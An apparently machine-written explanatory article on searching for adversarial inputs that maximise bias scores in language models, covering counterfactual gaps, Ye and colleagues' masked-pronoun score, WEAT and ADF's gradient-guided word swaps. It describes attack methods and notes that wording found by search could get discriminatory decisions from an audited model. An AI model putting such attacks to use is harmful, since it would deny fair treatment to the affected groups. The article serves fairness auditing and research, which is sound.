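# Bias scores as search objectives for adversarial inputs to language models

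## What it means to search with a bias score

Searching with a bias score is a way to find inputs on which a language model treats social groups differently. A program takes an ordinary sentence, makes small changes to it, runs the model on each changed version and keeps the versions that raise a number called the bias score. It repeats this until the score stops rising or time runs out. The result is a sentence, or a large collection of sentences, for which the model's answer depends heavily on the group mentioned, such as whether the text refers to a man or a woman, or to an Asian or an American.

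The technique combines two older lines of research. Work on adversarial attacks looks for inputs that make a model answer wrongly. Work on fairness testing compares a model's answers to texts that differ only in the group they mention, usually using a fixed list of sentences. The combined technique searches for sentences that reveal bias, as an adversarial attack searches for inputs that cause errors. In *Adversarial Examples Generation for Reducing Implicit Gender Bias in Pre-trained Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2021) proposed using a gender-bias metric to guide the generation of test sentences, but left the generation to future work. One of their scores compares how probable a model finds a male and a female word at a hidden position.

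### Three kinds of model

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed list of classes. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, uses sentiment analysis as its main example, where the classifier labels a film review "positive" or "negative". A probabilistic classifier also returns the probability of each class. Bias searches mostly use the probability, because changing a word can shift it by 0.01 even when the predicted class stays the same.

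A masked language model learns by filling in blanks. The training procedure for BERT, the best-known example, selects 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, hides most of those, and trains the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. For each blank, the model returns a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Such models do not write running text, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, but a developer can add a small classifier to one and fine-tune it (train it further) on labelled examples. Many of the classifiers in the bias literature are built on BERT.

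Chatbots are instruction-tuned models, which means their training continues on instructions paired with suitable responses. A model that has only learned to predict the next word tends to continue a request instead of carrying it out. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

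An instruction-tuned model normally answers in free text, which gives a tester no single probability to compare, but the tester can get one by restricting the model's possible answers. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave mortgage applications to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, and blocked every next token except "A" for approve and "B" for deny. The difference between the raw scores for the two letters then measures how strongly the model favours approval, so a search can treat the model as a classifier with two classes.

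### Adversarial examples and counterfactual pairs

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, roughly defines an adversarial example as an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but changes the model's prediction to something an attacker wants. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) show one against a BERT sentiment classifier in *TextAttack*, a software library for such attacks. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% probability, but when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", it rated the sentence negative with 100% probability. The second rating is clearly wrong, since the two words mean nearly the same thing here and the first review was favourable. The attack depends on knowing the right answer, because a changed prediction counts as an error only if it differs from that answer.

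Fairness testers instead use pairs of inputs, called counterfactual pairs, that are identical except for a name or a protected word. A protected word is one that signals group membership, such as "he", "actress" or the name of a nationality. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) describe a toxic-comment classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability. They regard such examples as a special class of adversarial examples, in which the small change to the input changes the group it mentions.

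The second member of the pair is necessary because one mortgage applicant's low approval score could reflect a low income rather than bias. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about chatbots, arguing that it is unclear whether a difference between answers reflects bias unless the tester compares answers to variants of one question that differ only in the sensitive attribute.

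A bias score is a number computed from a model's outputs that grows as the model treats social groups more differently. The simplest one is the size of the counterfactual gap, the difference between the model's outputs on the two members of a pair. In the notation of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, it is

F(x; p) = f(x ⊕ p) − f(x)

Here x is a sentence, p is a pair of protected words such as (he, she), x ⊕ p is the sentence after the swap, and f is the probability the model gives to a chosen class. The gap lies between −1 and 1. For the toxicity classifier, with p = (gay, straight), it is 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. The sign shows which version scores higher. A search for unequal treatment in either direction uses the absolute value |F|, while a search for harm to a particular group keeps the sign. For more than two groups, Garg and colleagues average the absolute gap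 over all the swaps.

The formula uses the model's outputs for the two versions of a text but not the correct answer. This is the main practical advantage of using the gap as a search objective, the quantity that a search tries to make as large as possible. The search can start from any text, including unlabelled text, and score thousands of new sentences without asking a person to label them. It also means that the gap doesn't measure the error rate. A classifier that gives a favourable review a 55% chance of being positive in its female version and 95% in its male version labels both correctly but has a gap of 0.40. If it gave both versions 5%, it would label both incorrectly and have a gap of zero.

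A gap between the scores of a pair is evidence of bias only if both members deserve the same answer. Garg and colleagues contrast "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". Internet users often use the first as an insult but rarely the second, so a toxicity classifier should score them differently, and forcing the scores to match could hurt the more vulnerable group. The searcher therefore doesn't need a label giving the right answer, but does need grounds for thinking the answer is the same for both members, a weaker requirement that is easier to forget.

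### The search problem and its four parts

All of this fits into one problem statement. Given a seed sentence x (the original sentence from which the search starts), find the sentence x′ among the permitted edits of x for which the bias score B(x′) is largest, subject to checks on label, meaning and fluency. In symbols:

maximise B(x′) over all x′ in E(x) that pass the checks

where E(x) is the set of sentences that the permitted edits can reach.

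The statement has four parts: an objective, a set of permitted edits, some checks and a search procedure. This division comes from Morris and colleagues, who call the parts goal function, transformation, constraints and search method, and who rebuilt 16 published attacks from them. They note that a researcher can make a new attack by replacing a single part. For instance, TextFooler, the attack behind the "spotless" example, targets classifiers, but with a different goal function its other three parts would attack a translation system. Using a bias score as the goal function is the same kind of replacement. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes each text attack as a constrained search problem defined by its choice of the four parts. Specifying those parts also fully describes any search with a bias score.

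Take ADF, a method from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*. It looks for discriminatory inputs, meaning inputs whose predicted label changes when only a protected word is swapped. Next to TextFooler it looks like this:

| Part | TextFooler (ordinary attack) | ADF on text (bias search) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A wrong label | A large difference between the model's outputs on a counterfactual pair |
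| Permitted edits | Replace words with near-synonyms | Replace unprotected words with words of similar meaning |
| Checks | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Similarity of the replacement words |
| Search procedure | Try the most influential words first | Follow the model's gradients, first across the data set, then around each find |

The right-hand column involves two different changes to the text. The search edits the unprotected part of the sentence. The program also swaps the protected word each time it computes the bias score, but this swap does not count as an edit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call their framework "double perturbation" because of these two changes.

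The checks throw out edits that leave bad English or spoil the comparison. In an ordinary attack they hold the edited sentence against the seed, because the attacker wants the seed's label to carry over. A bias search can be more relaxed. The sentences that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues generate need not keep the seed's meaning, since the only thing under study is the difference that the swap makes to the new sentence. (They maximise |F| when p is a pair of synonyms. For protected words they average F over all the generated sentences, so the same gap serves them there as a measurement and not as a search objective.)

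A search procedure is necessary because there are too many candidates to try them all. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) calculates that a text of N words with M possible substitutes for each has (M + 1)^N − 1 edited versions. A ten-word sentence with five substitutes per word has 60,466,175, and a bias search has to run the model twice on each, once per member of the pair. Practical methods search only a small part of this space. Beam search keeps the best few candidates at each step and edits those further. Genetic algorithms, which produce new candidates from a population of good ones, are another common choice.

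### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a classifier over sentences from staff reviews, and f is the probability it assigns to the class "promote". The classifier and its numbers are invented. The seed sentence is "The engineer said she would join the project", and the swap p changes "she" to "he". The search may replace one word other than the pronoun. The checks require grammatical English and a pronoun that refers to the same person before and after the swap. The objective is |F|.

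| Sentence | f with "she" | f with "he" | F | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer said she would join the project (seed) | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.02 | |
| The engineer **stated** she would join the project | 0.66 | 0.71 | +0.05 | pass |
| The engineer said she would **lead** the project | 0.61 | 0.78 | +0.17 | pass |
| The **mother** said she would join the project | 0.38 | 0.69 | +0.31 | fail |

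The edit with "mother" has by far the largest gap, and a search without checks would return it. But in "The mother said he would join the project", "he" is not the mother, so the pair compares a mother with some unnamed man. Its gap is weak evidence of how the classifier treats a woman and a man in the same position. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues guard against this with a blacklist that keeps their program from inserting gendered words. Once "mother" is excluded, "lead" has the largest gap, at 0.17.

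"Lead" does not mean "join", so under a rule that the edited sentence must keep the seed's meaning, the search would reject it and choose "stated", with a score of 0.05. The looser rule seems right for this purpose, because leading a project is as good a reason to promote a woman as a man. The pair is therefore still a fair comparison, even though the edit changes the seed's meaning.

If the company promotes anyone who scores above 0.5, the winning sentence is not yet a discriminatory input, because both versions get the label "promote". The search can run another round from that sentence. Suppose it tries "The engineer insisted she would lead the project" and gets 0.46 with "she" and 0.75 with "he". The gap is now 0.29, and only the "he" version gets the label "promote". A tester who tried only the seed would have seen a gap of 0.02 and missed this case.

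### Who searches, and what they can see

An auditor runs such a search to learn whether a model has a problem that a fixed test would miss. In the mortgage study, Tripathy and Buckmann first ran a conventional audit with 1,500 pairs of applications, matched on income, credit score and loan and differing only in whether Americans associate the applicant's name with Black or white people. Approval rates and confidence were about equal for the two groups. They then had a second language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly. This produced wordings that led to significant bias against applicants with Black-associated names, even without an explicit request for biased outcomes. An auditor wants such wordings to be natural enough that a real lender might have written them.

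A developer wants many discriminatory inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that a few are often inadequate and that the aim should be to generate as many as possible for retraining. The developer also has to know which pairs of prompts should get equal answers, or retraining will teach the model the wrong behavior. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a set of about 2,500 prompt pairs for this kind of training, each labeled for whether demographic information affects what a correct response requires.

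An attacker needs only one input that works reliably and has no reason to care whether it is typical of the model's behaviour, though an auditor should care a good deal. A dishonest lender or a saboteur could use wording like that in the mortgage study to get discriminatory decisions from a model that had passed its audit. A reviewer could easily miss this because the prompt never mentions race.

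How a search works depends on the searcher's access to the model. With white-box access, the searcher can inspect the model's internals, including its gradients. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how much the output would change if each number rose slightly. A program can use one such calculation to estimate which substitutions would raise the bias score most, then run the model only on the promising ones. With black-box access, the searcher sees only the outputs and has to try each edit to learn its effect.

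Sources differ on whether a method that sees a model's probabilities counts as black-box. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call their method black-box although it uses the model's probabilities, and NIST also allows a black-box attacker to receive confidence scores. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify access to probabilities as "grey-box", a middle category. The broader definition of black-box is more convenient for bias searches, but in practice it matters a lot whether a search has probabilities or only labels. With labels alone, F can only be −1, 0 or 1. In the invented example, the seed, "stated" and "lead" would all score 0, so the scores would give no reason to continue from "lead" rather than the other two. The only first-round edit with a score above 0 would be the invalid one.

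Developers have white-box access to their own models, and anyone has it to a model whose weights are public. Casper and colleagues found in 2024 that outside auditors of commercial models have mostly been limited to queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should get at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that this minimum is too low, because a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning, and because white-box attacks find failures more efficiently. A sentence with a gap of 0.29 has that gap however it was found, so the dispute hardly matters when a search succeeds. It matters a lot when a search finds nothing, because a weak search and an even-handed model produce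 the same result.

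## The masked-pronoun score and the proposal to generate sentences with it

Measuring the counterfactual gap takes two runs of the model, one for each member of a pair. A masked language model needs only one run, because the tester can hide the pronoun and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "he" and "she" in its place. Ye and colleagues built a bias score on this comparison in 2021. Their score is about as simple as a bias score can be, and a little arithmetic shows where a search using it would go wrong.

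### Structural and contextual bias

Ye and colleagues targeted what they call implicit gender bias, which comes from the sentence as a whole rather than from individual words. They adapted two types of it from *Proposed Taxonomy for Gender Bias in Text* (Hitti, Jang and colleagues, 2019).

Structural bias occurs when a gendered pronoun refers to a gender-neutral term and nothing else in the text indicates the person's gender. One of Ye and colleagues' examples is "The belly dancer dances on stage shaking her hips and body", where only "her" indicates that the dancer is a woman. "A girl will always want to play with her Barbie doll" expresses a stereotype but is not structural bias, because "girl" already specifies the gender.

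Contextual bias has no grammatical pattern, and a reader needs some knowledge of the world to notice it. One example is "Presidential candidates need their wives to support them throughout their campaign", which casts wives as helpers and overlooks candidates who have husbands. A program can't detect such bias by matching pronouns to nouns, so Ye and colleagues worked mainly on structural bias.

Hitti and colleagues defined the structural type more narrowly. They wanted statements about people in general, such as "A programmer must always carry his laptop with him", where "his" implies that all programmers are male. Their biggest difficulty was finding texts with such statements, and they ended up using film reviews and nine texts from Project Gutenberg, including legal works and scouting handbooks. Ye and colleagues used a very different source, which affects what we can conclude from their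 sentences.

### From 73,547 captions to 663 blanks

The sentences came from a data set of multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video, introduced in *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018). Each question opens with a video caption and offers four continuations. The data set's full name includes "adversarial" because its makers selected wrong continuations that simple classifiers could not spot by style. Ye and colleagues took only the opening sentence of each training question, which left out the adversarial part. This gave them 73,547 sentences, probably with repeats, since the full data set has 113,557 questions but only 92,221 distinct contexts.

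They then filtered the sentences as follows:

1. Keep a sentence only if it contains exactly one gendered pronoun, such as "he", "his" or "herself".
2. Drop it if it contains any other sex indicator, their term for gendered pronouns together with words like "sister", "boy" and "actress". A model could use such a word to infer the pronoun.
3. Run a coreference resolver, a program that groups the expressions referring to the same person or thing. Keep the sentence only if some group consists of two expressions, one the pronoun and the other anything except "someone".
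4. Hide the pronoun.

This left 663 sentences, or 0.9% of the original number. Four members of the team reviewed them and counted a sentence as gender-biased if at least three agreed. They accepted 602, or 91%, and call this figure the accuracy of the method. The figure reflects the filter designers' own judgement of the sentences and doesn't measure how any model behaves. When Hitti and colleagues had human labellers review the output of a similar filter, the labellers accepted 808 of 1,627 sentences, about half. The texts were different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the 91% deserves some caution.

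The label is also questionable because a caption describes a particular person on screen. SWAG's film captions use "someone" in place of characters' names, as Zellers and colleagues mention in a footnote. Whoever wrote "Someone winds up his right arm and knocks the fighter down", another of Ye and colleagues' examples, had very likely just watched a man do it, and so didn't have to assume the person's gender. The same may be true of the belly dancer, and by Hitti and colleagues' standard many of the 602 sentences might not be biased.

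The test of the model does not depend on this. Once the pronoun is hidden, the model has no access to the video, so any strong preference for "his" comes from the model. The sentence only has to leave the gender open, and the first two steps are meant to ensure that it does.

Ye and colleagues do not explain an inconsistency in the third step. They say that they picked the "right arm" sentence from the filtered results, but its pronoun refers to "someone", and the stated rule excludes such sentences. The resolver may have wrongly linked "his" to "the fighter". Its F1 score (a combined measure of how many links it finds and how many of those are right) was 78.87 out of 100 on a standard test, so such mistakes are to be expected.

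### The score and what BERT did

For a masked sentence s, the masked-pronoun score is

bias(s) = P(m) / (P(m) + P(f))

where P(m) is the highest probability that the model gives to any male word among its top ten predictions for the blank, and P(f) is the same for female words. A score of 0.5 means no preference, 1 means that all the weight is on the male word, and 0 that it is all on the female word. Strictly speaking, then, the score grows with a preference for men. A search for bias in either direction would have to maximise its distance from 0.5.

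Ye and colleagues give the probabilities for three cases:

| Sentence | Model | P(m) | P(f) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ___ stands up next to someone | BERT | 0.435 | 0.195 | 0.69 |
| Someone winds up ___ right arm … | BERT-uncased | 0.142 | 0.113 | 0.56 |
| Someone winds up ___ right arm … | DistilBERT | 0.542 | 0.0305 | 0.95 |

The first score is 0.435 / 0.630. On the "right arm" sentence, BERT is nearly indifferent, while DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT, strongly prefers "his". Ye and colleagues conclude that DistilBERT has the more severe bias, which is true for this sentence. They ran all the sentences through DistilBERT but report overall results only for two versions of BERT, one that ignores capital letters (uncased) and one that does not (cased):

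| | BERT-uncased | BERT-cased |
|---|---|---|
| Male-biased sentences | 542 (average score 0.556) | 575 (average score 0.550) |
| Female-biased sentences | 65 (average score 0.470) | 43 (average score 0.483) |
| Gendered words below 5% or absent | 33 | 45 |
| Total | 640 | 663 |

The counts for the uncased model leave out 23 of the 663 sentences, but this hardly affects the overall result. Both models give the male word a higher probability than the female one in the great majority of sentences, but the difference is small. A score of 0.556 means the male word is 1.25 times as probable.

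Ye and colleagues count a model as biased on a sentence if the score falls outside the range from 0.5 − δ to 0.5 + δ, but they give no value for δ. If every sentence in the female-biased group scored below 0.5 − δ, then the group's average did too. That average is 0.483 for BERT-cased, so δ would be at most 0.017. At that limit, a model counts as biased if one word is about 7% more probable than the other.

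*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) used a much looser threshold. It compared the probabilities of the "he" and "she" versions of whole sentences, and counted a model as neutral unless one version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. Applied to the masked-pronoun score, this threshold would make everything between 0.38 and 0.62 neutral, including the average "male-biased" sentence in both versions of BERT.

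The small lean might also have nothing to do with the sentences. A model trained on text that mentions men more often may favour "he" in any blank whatever. The usual correction, which Kurita and colleagues introduced in 2019, is to hide the informative word as well and see what preference remains. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, use it in this form:

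association = log(p / p_prior)

Here p is the probability of the gendered word in the blank, and p_prior is its probability when the trait or profession is also hidden. Suppose a model fills the blank in "___ is a plumber" with "he" at probability 0.60 and "she" at 0.20, and that these become 0.45 and 0.30 when "plumber" is hidden. The word "plumber" then doubles the odds of "he" against "she", from 1.5 to 3. The masked-pronoun score for the sentence, 0.75, combines this effect with the model's prior preference for "he".

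Ye and colleagues report no such baseline. Their sentence about standing up next to someone scores 0.69, well above the average for the filtered sentences, even though standing up is not a stereotype of any group. This is a single example with the pronoun in a different position, but its score is consistent with a general male default that could explain the whole result.

A statistically significant difference can still be small. Shrestha and colleagues repeated an earlier study of 104 nouns and again found a significant preference for male words, but gender explained only about 6% of the variation in the association scores. Ye and colleagues report neither a significance test nor an effect size.

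### Generation as future work

Ye and colleagues did not generate adversarial examples or reduce bias, although the paper's title mentions both. No program wrote or edited a sentence. The filter selected sentences without using any model's bias score, and the researchers measured the sentences with the score only afterwards. They ran no attack, so there is no attack success rate (the share of attempts in which an attack makes a model fail). They also did not retrain a model on the 663 sentences. They acknowledge this, and list both metric-guided generation and a test of whether the examples reduce bias as future work.

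The paper therefore provides a filtered corpus, a measurement on two models and a proposal. It gives no evidence on whether a bias score can guide a search. That evidence has to come from programs that edit sentences to raise a score.

The paper is also not entirely clear about which metric should guide generation. The section that defines the "implicit gender bias metric" describes an association test over phrases, and Ye and colleagues say they would use this test to guide generation. They introduce the masked-pronoun score later and use it to compute their results. They report no figures from the association test and leave to future study whether the two metrics agree.

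### The association test over phrases

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, comes from a 2017 paper by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words, and it measures how close two embeddings are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The tester chooses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male words and female words. For a single target w, the association is

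s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

It is positive if w lies closer to the male words. The test statistic then compares the two target sets:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

To check whether S is larger than chance would produce, the tester pools X and Y, then recomputes S for many or all of the ways to split the pool into two sets of equal size. If few splits give a value as large as the original, the association is unlikely to be due to chance.

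Ye and colleagues extend the test by letting the targets include phrases for behaviour that anyone might engage in but that stereotypes assign to one gender, such as "knocks the fighter down" and "wear a revealing dress". This is a sensible step from single words towards sentences, but it suits a search badly, because a search that edits one sentence at a time needs a score for that sentence, and the test scores sets. With eight phrases in X and eight in Y, there are 12,870 ways to split the pool, so a result can be unlikely to arise by chance, but with one phrase on each side there are only two, so the observed order would come up half the time by chance.

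One could drop the outer sums and use s(w, A, B) by itself, with w the embedding of the whole sentence. This gives every candidate a score, but the score can change for reasons that may have nothing to do with gender. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) extended WEAT to sentences by putting each word into nearly empty templates such as "This is <word>", so that little except the inserted word would affect the embedding. A search, by contrast, keeps changing the surrounding words, and these changes also affect the embedding. The searcher also has to decide how to combine the embeddings of many words into one, and a different choice may rank the candidates differently.

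WEAT measures distances between phrases inside the model, and two phrases can be close together even if the model never predicts the wrong pronoun. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also reports that Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The masked-pronoun score is at least computed from the model's output, and it looks like the better of the two candidates for a search.

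### Two nearly impossible words

The trouble with the masked-pronoun score is that it is a ratio, and a ratio can be extreme when both of its parts are tiny. Take the sentence with which BERT gave 0.435 to "he" and 0.195 to "she", and let a search insert two words:

| Sentence | P(m) | P(f) | Score | P(m) − P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ___ stands up next to someone | 0.435 | 0.195 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
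| ___ of them stands up next to someone | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |

The second row is invented, but the pattern is easy to produce. The word that fits the blank is now "one" or "each", so a competent model assigns almost no probability to either pronoun. Within that small probability, "he" happens to be 20 times as likely as "she". A search would rank this sentence far above the original, although it provides almost no evidence about how the model treats men and women.

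Reading only the top ten predictions makes the problem worse, because a word with a probability of 0.0005 will often not be among them. If the program then sets P(f) to zero, the score jumps to 1, so a search can reach the maximum by moving "she" from tenth place to eleventh. Reading both probabilities from the full vocabulary removes this jump but doesn't fix the underlying problem.

Taking logarithms does not help either. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Do PLMs and Annotators Share the Same Gender Bias?*, scored 19,785 sentences from Chinese newspapers by log(P(m) / P(f)), which ranks sentences in the same order as the masked-pronoun score. Of their five models, ELECTRA had the highest average bias, 0.779, against 0.540 for the basic BERT. But on a separate set of 215 sentences in which the text does reveal the gender, ELECTRA chose the right word only 50.2% of the time, about the rate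 expected by chance, while the other models were right 81 to 84% of the time. ELECTRA is trained mainly to spot words that have replaced the originals, not to fill in blanks. Its probabilities for the blank were therefore probably close to noise, which produced large ratios.

The obvious fix is for the search to accept a candidate only if P(m) + P(f) is at least, say, 0.2. The original sentence passes with 0.63, BERT's "right arm" sentence passes with 0.255, and the "of them" sentence fails with 0.0105. Ye and colleagues used a similar rule when they counted results, setting aside sentences where gendered words got less than 5%, but they did not build it into the score.

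Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, met the same problem when they searched through modified versions of a model for one with little bias. Low bias requires the male and female probabilities to be close together, but a model that gave both words a probability near zero would meet that requirement and be useless. Their balanced score also rewards a high sum of the two probabilities, expressly to avoid such trivial solutions.

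A searcher could avoid choosing a floor by weighting the score's distance from 0.5 by the total probability. The algebra is short:

(bias(s) − 0.5) × (P(m) + P(f)) = (P(m) − P(f)) / 2

So the weighted score is just half the plain difference, which is 0.12 for the original sentence and about 0.005 for the edited one. But the plain difference favours blanks where grammar makes a pronoun almost certain. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40 give a larger difference than 0.20 and 0.08, though the second pair shows the stronger preference (a score of 0.71 against 0.58). For a search meant to find strong preferences, the ratio with a floor seems the better choice, though the top-scoring sentences may be only just above the floor.

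Neither version rules out odd sentences. To reduce their influence, Shrestha and colleagues weight each sentence by the inverse of its pseudo-perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the sentence's words, predicting each from the rest. With BERT-large, "She is a considerate person" has a pseudo-perplexity of 1.8 and "She is a concerned person" has 13.8, so the first gets almost eight times as much weight. A search could also use pseudo-perplexity to check each edit.

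### Context that gives the gender away

A search that may insert words can also raise the score by revealing the person's gender. For example, it can turn "The engineer said ___ would join the project" into "The engineer, a father of two, said ___ would join the project". The score then moves towards 1, and no floor will prevent this because "he" is now both probable and correct.

The ban on sex indicators prevents this edit if the program applies it to every candidate, not just the seed sentence. But a list of gendered nouns and pronouns would miss "The engineer stroked a long beard," which contains neither. Zhu and colleagues had people sort their sentences by whether the gender could be inferred, and the clues they found included biological sex and prior knowledge, which a list of gendered nouns would not cover.

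Cases are harder when the added words carry a stereotype but give no evidence of the person's gender. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested 124 concepts that people associate with one gender, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store. In the direct condition, a person engages with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the indirect condition, the concept is only part of the scene ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). For four base models, which have had no instruction tuning, they measured how far each sentence shifted the log-odds of a female against a male pronoun as the next word, compared with a matched sentence that names nothing gendered. The average shift towards the stereotyped gender was 0.81 in the direct condition and 0.66 in the indirect one, which is 81% as large.

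If the logarithms are natural, a shift of 0.66 would move a blank from 0.50 to 0.66 on the masked-pronoun scale, which is more than the average lean that Ye and colleagues found. A search that can add a few words would soon find that mentioning shops shifts the score. It isn't obvious that such additions should be banned, because walking past a hardware store is no reason to think someone is a man, and a model that makes this inference is biased in the sense the search is meant to uncover. Chen and colleagues' score is better for this type of search because it also uses a matched control, which subtracts the model's general preference and isolates the added concept's effect.

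A stricter ban is possible. Belem and colleagues gave every word a number for how much more it goes with "she" than with "he" in the Pile, a large collection of training text:

δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict. A sentence passes only if every word's δ is within a chosen limit in either direction. (This δ is unrelated to Ye and colleagues' threshold.) Both the "he" and the "she" version must also sound natural, which would exclude blanks like the one before "of them".

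At a limit of 0.65, the ban left only about 26% of WinoBias, a standard set of sentences about occupations. So Belem and colleagues had ChatGPT write new sentences around 500 nearly neutral words, produced the opposite-gender version of each sentence, and removed the unnatural pairs and those that broke the limit. This is close to the generator that Ye and colleagues had in mind, except that Belem and colleagues did not use the bias of the tested models to choose the sentences.

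Even so, the 28 models tested were neutral on only 9 to 41% of the sentences, and 22 of them preferred the male version of "We appreciate that ___'s here". Some of this may again be a general male default. The overall frequencies of "he" and "she" cancel out in δ(w) but not in the comparison of the two sentence versions, so a model that merely reproduced the frequencies of its training text could fail the test on perfectly neutral sentences.

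Banning evidence of gender is always necessary, because otherwise the score measures reading comprehension. Whether to also ban every word with a gendered association depends on the purpose. That ban narrows the test to whether the model favors one gender when the sentence contains no such associations, and it removes most of the stereotypes an auditor would want to know about. An auditor would probably do best to allow these words and subtract a control.

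Explicit gender cues do not always have the expected effect. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT from scratch and examined its internal representation of professions in sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). The representation often stayed on the male side despite the pronoun. If such a model also filled a later blank with "he", that would be an error with a known right answer, so one could search for it with an ordinary adversarial attack, without a bias score.

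### Human judges and chatbots

Ye and colleagues relied on their own agreement to decide which sentences were biased. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that people agree much less about which gender a blank suggests to them. Their three annotators, selected for low scores on two sexism questionnaires, reached an agreement of 0.888 (1 is perfect) when the text revealed the gender, and 0.045, hardly better than chance, when it did not. The models' scores correlated only weakly with the annotators' (about 0.11 to 0.12, and zero for ELECTRA). A person looking at a high-scoring sentence therefore probably can't confirm the score by intuition, but can reliably check whether the sentence contains a clue to the gender.

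Chatbots need a different set-up. Chen and colleagues left instruction-tuned models out of their probability measurements because those models give a negligible probability to "he" or "she" at the position in question, which is the problem of tiny ratios again. One way round this is to ask the model to choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun for a blank, as *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) does. The paper reverses the order of the two options in half the runs because models tend to favour an option for its position. A search that ignored this could maximise a preference for whichever option comes first.

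Asking a model to pick a pronoun can also distort the score. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) finds that when a prompt makes it obvious that gender is under evaluation, models shift towards neutral pronouns, mostly in place of "he". The masked-pronoun score counts only "he" and "she". Suppose a model gives 0.45 to "he", 0.15 to "she" and 0.30 to "they", and that a more test-like prompt changes these to 0.12, 0.08 and 0.70. The score falls from 0.75 to 0.60, though the model's treatment of men and women in ordinary use may not have changed. A search for high scores would usefully discard edits that make a prompt look like a test, but it cannot remove the fixed instruction to pick a pronoun, which comes with every candidate and may lower all their scores.

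## Swapping words to widen the gap between groups

Ye and colleagues used a filter to select sentences, without editing them. At about the same time, software-testing researchers were writing programs that edit a text a few words at a time until a classifier treats two groups differently. These programs use the counterfactual gap as their bias score and record a success only when the two members of a pair get different labels. One of them, ADF, follows the model's gradients, while another, ExpGA, uses a genetic algorithm and needs only output probabilities.

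### How ADF edits a comment

The Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), from Zhang and colleagues, began as a way of testing models that work on tables, such as census records. The 2021 version also works on text, and its running example is a classifier that labels comments from Wikipedia discussion pages as toxic or not. The program has a list of protected words for each category, with 160 entries for country alone. It takes a comment that contains at least one of them and proceeds as follows:

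1. Swap the protected word for every alternative on its list and run the classifier on each version. If any swap changes the label, store the comment as a discriminatory input and go on to the next comment.
2. If no swap does, keep the version x′ whose output differs most from that of the original comment x.
3. Compute the gradients for x and x′, and find the unprotected word on which they differ most.
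4. Replace that word, in both versions, with one of the ten words closest to it in meaning.
5. Return to step 1 with the edited comment, for up to ten rounds.

Step 2 picks the swap with the largest |F|, and steps 3 and 4 try to make |F| larger still. The difference in step 3 is what Zhang and colleagues call the word's impact:

impact(w) = maxᵢ |gᵢ(w) − g′ᵢ(w)|

The classifier represents each word w by 50 numbers. The gradient g(w) measures how the classifier's loss (its error against the comment's label) changes with each of those numbers in x, and g′(w) measures the same for x′. The impact is the largest difference between g(w) and g′(w) at any of the 50 positions.

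An invented example with three numbers per word shows what this picks out:

| Word | Gradient in x | Gradient in x′ | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| "terms" | (0.90, −0.40, 0.20) | (0.88, −0.41, 0.20) | 0.02 |
| "clearly" | (0.30, −0.10, 0.05) | (0.10, −0.15, 0.05) | 0.20 |

"Terms" has much more influence on the output than "clearly", but its influence is nearly the same in both versions. Changing it would shift both outputs together, and both labels might change at once. "Clearly" matters more in one version than in the other, so ADF changes that word.

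Zhang and colleagues illustrate the loop with a comment that criticises a list of racist terms "related to Jews and African Americans". The program swaps "African" for every other ethnic word on its list. "Latino" shifts the output most, but no swap changes the label. Among the words the program treats as unprotected, "Jews" has the highest impact. The program replaces it with "Gypsies", which is plainly not a synonym, from ten candidates that also include "Christians", "Germans" and "Nazis". After this edit, swapping the ethnic word does change the label.

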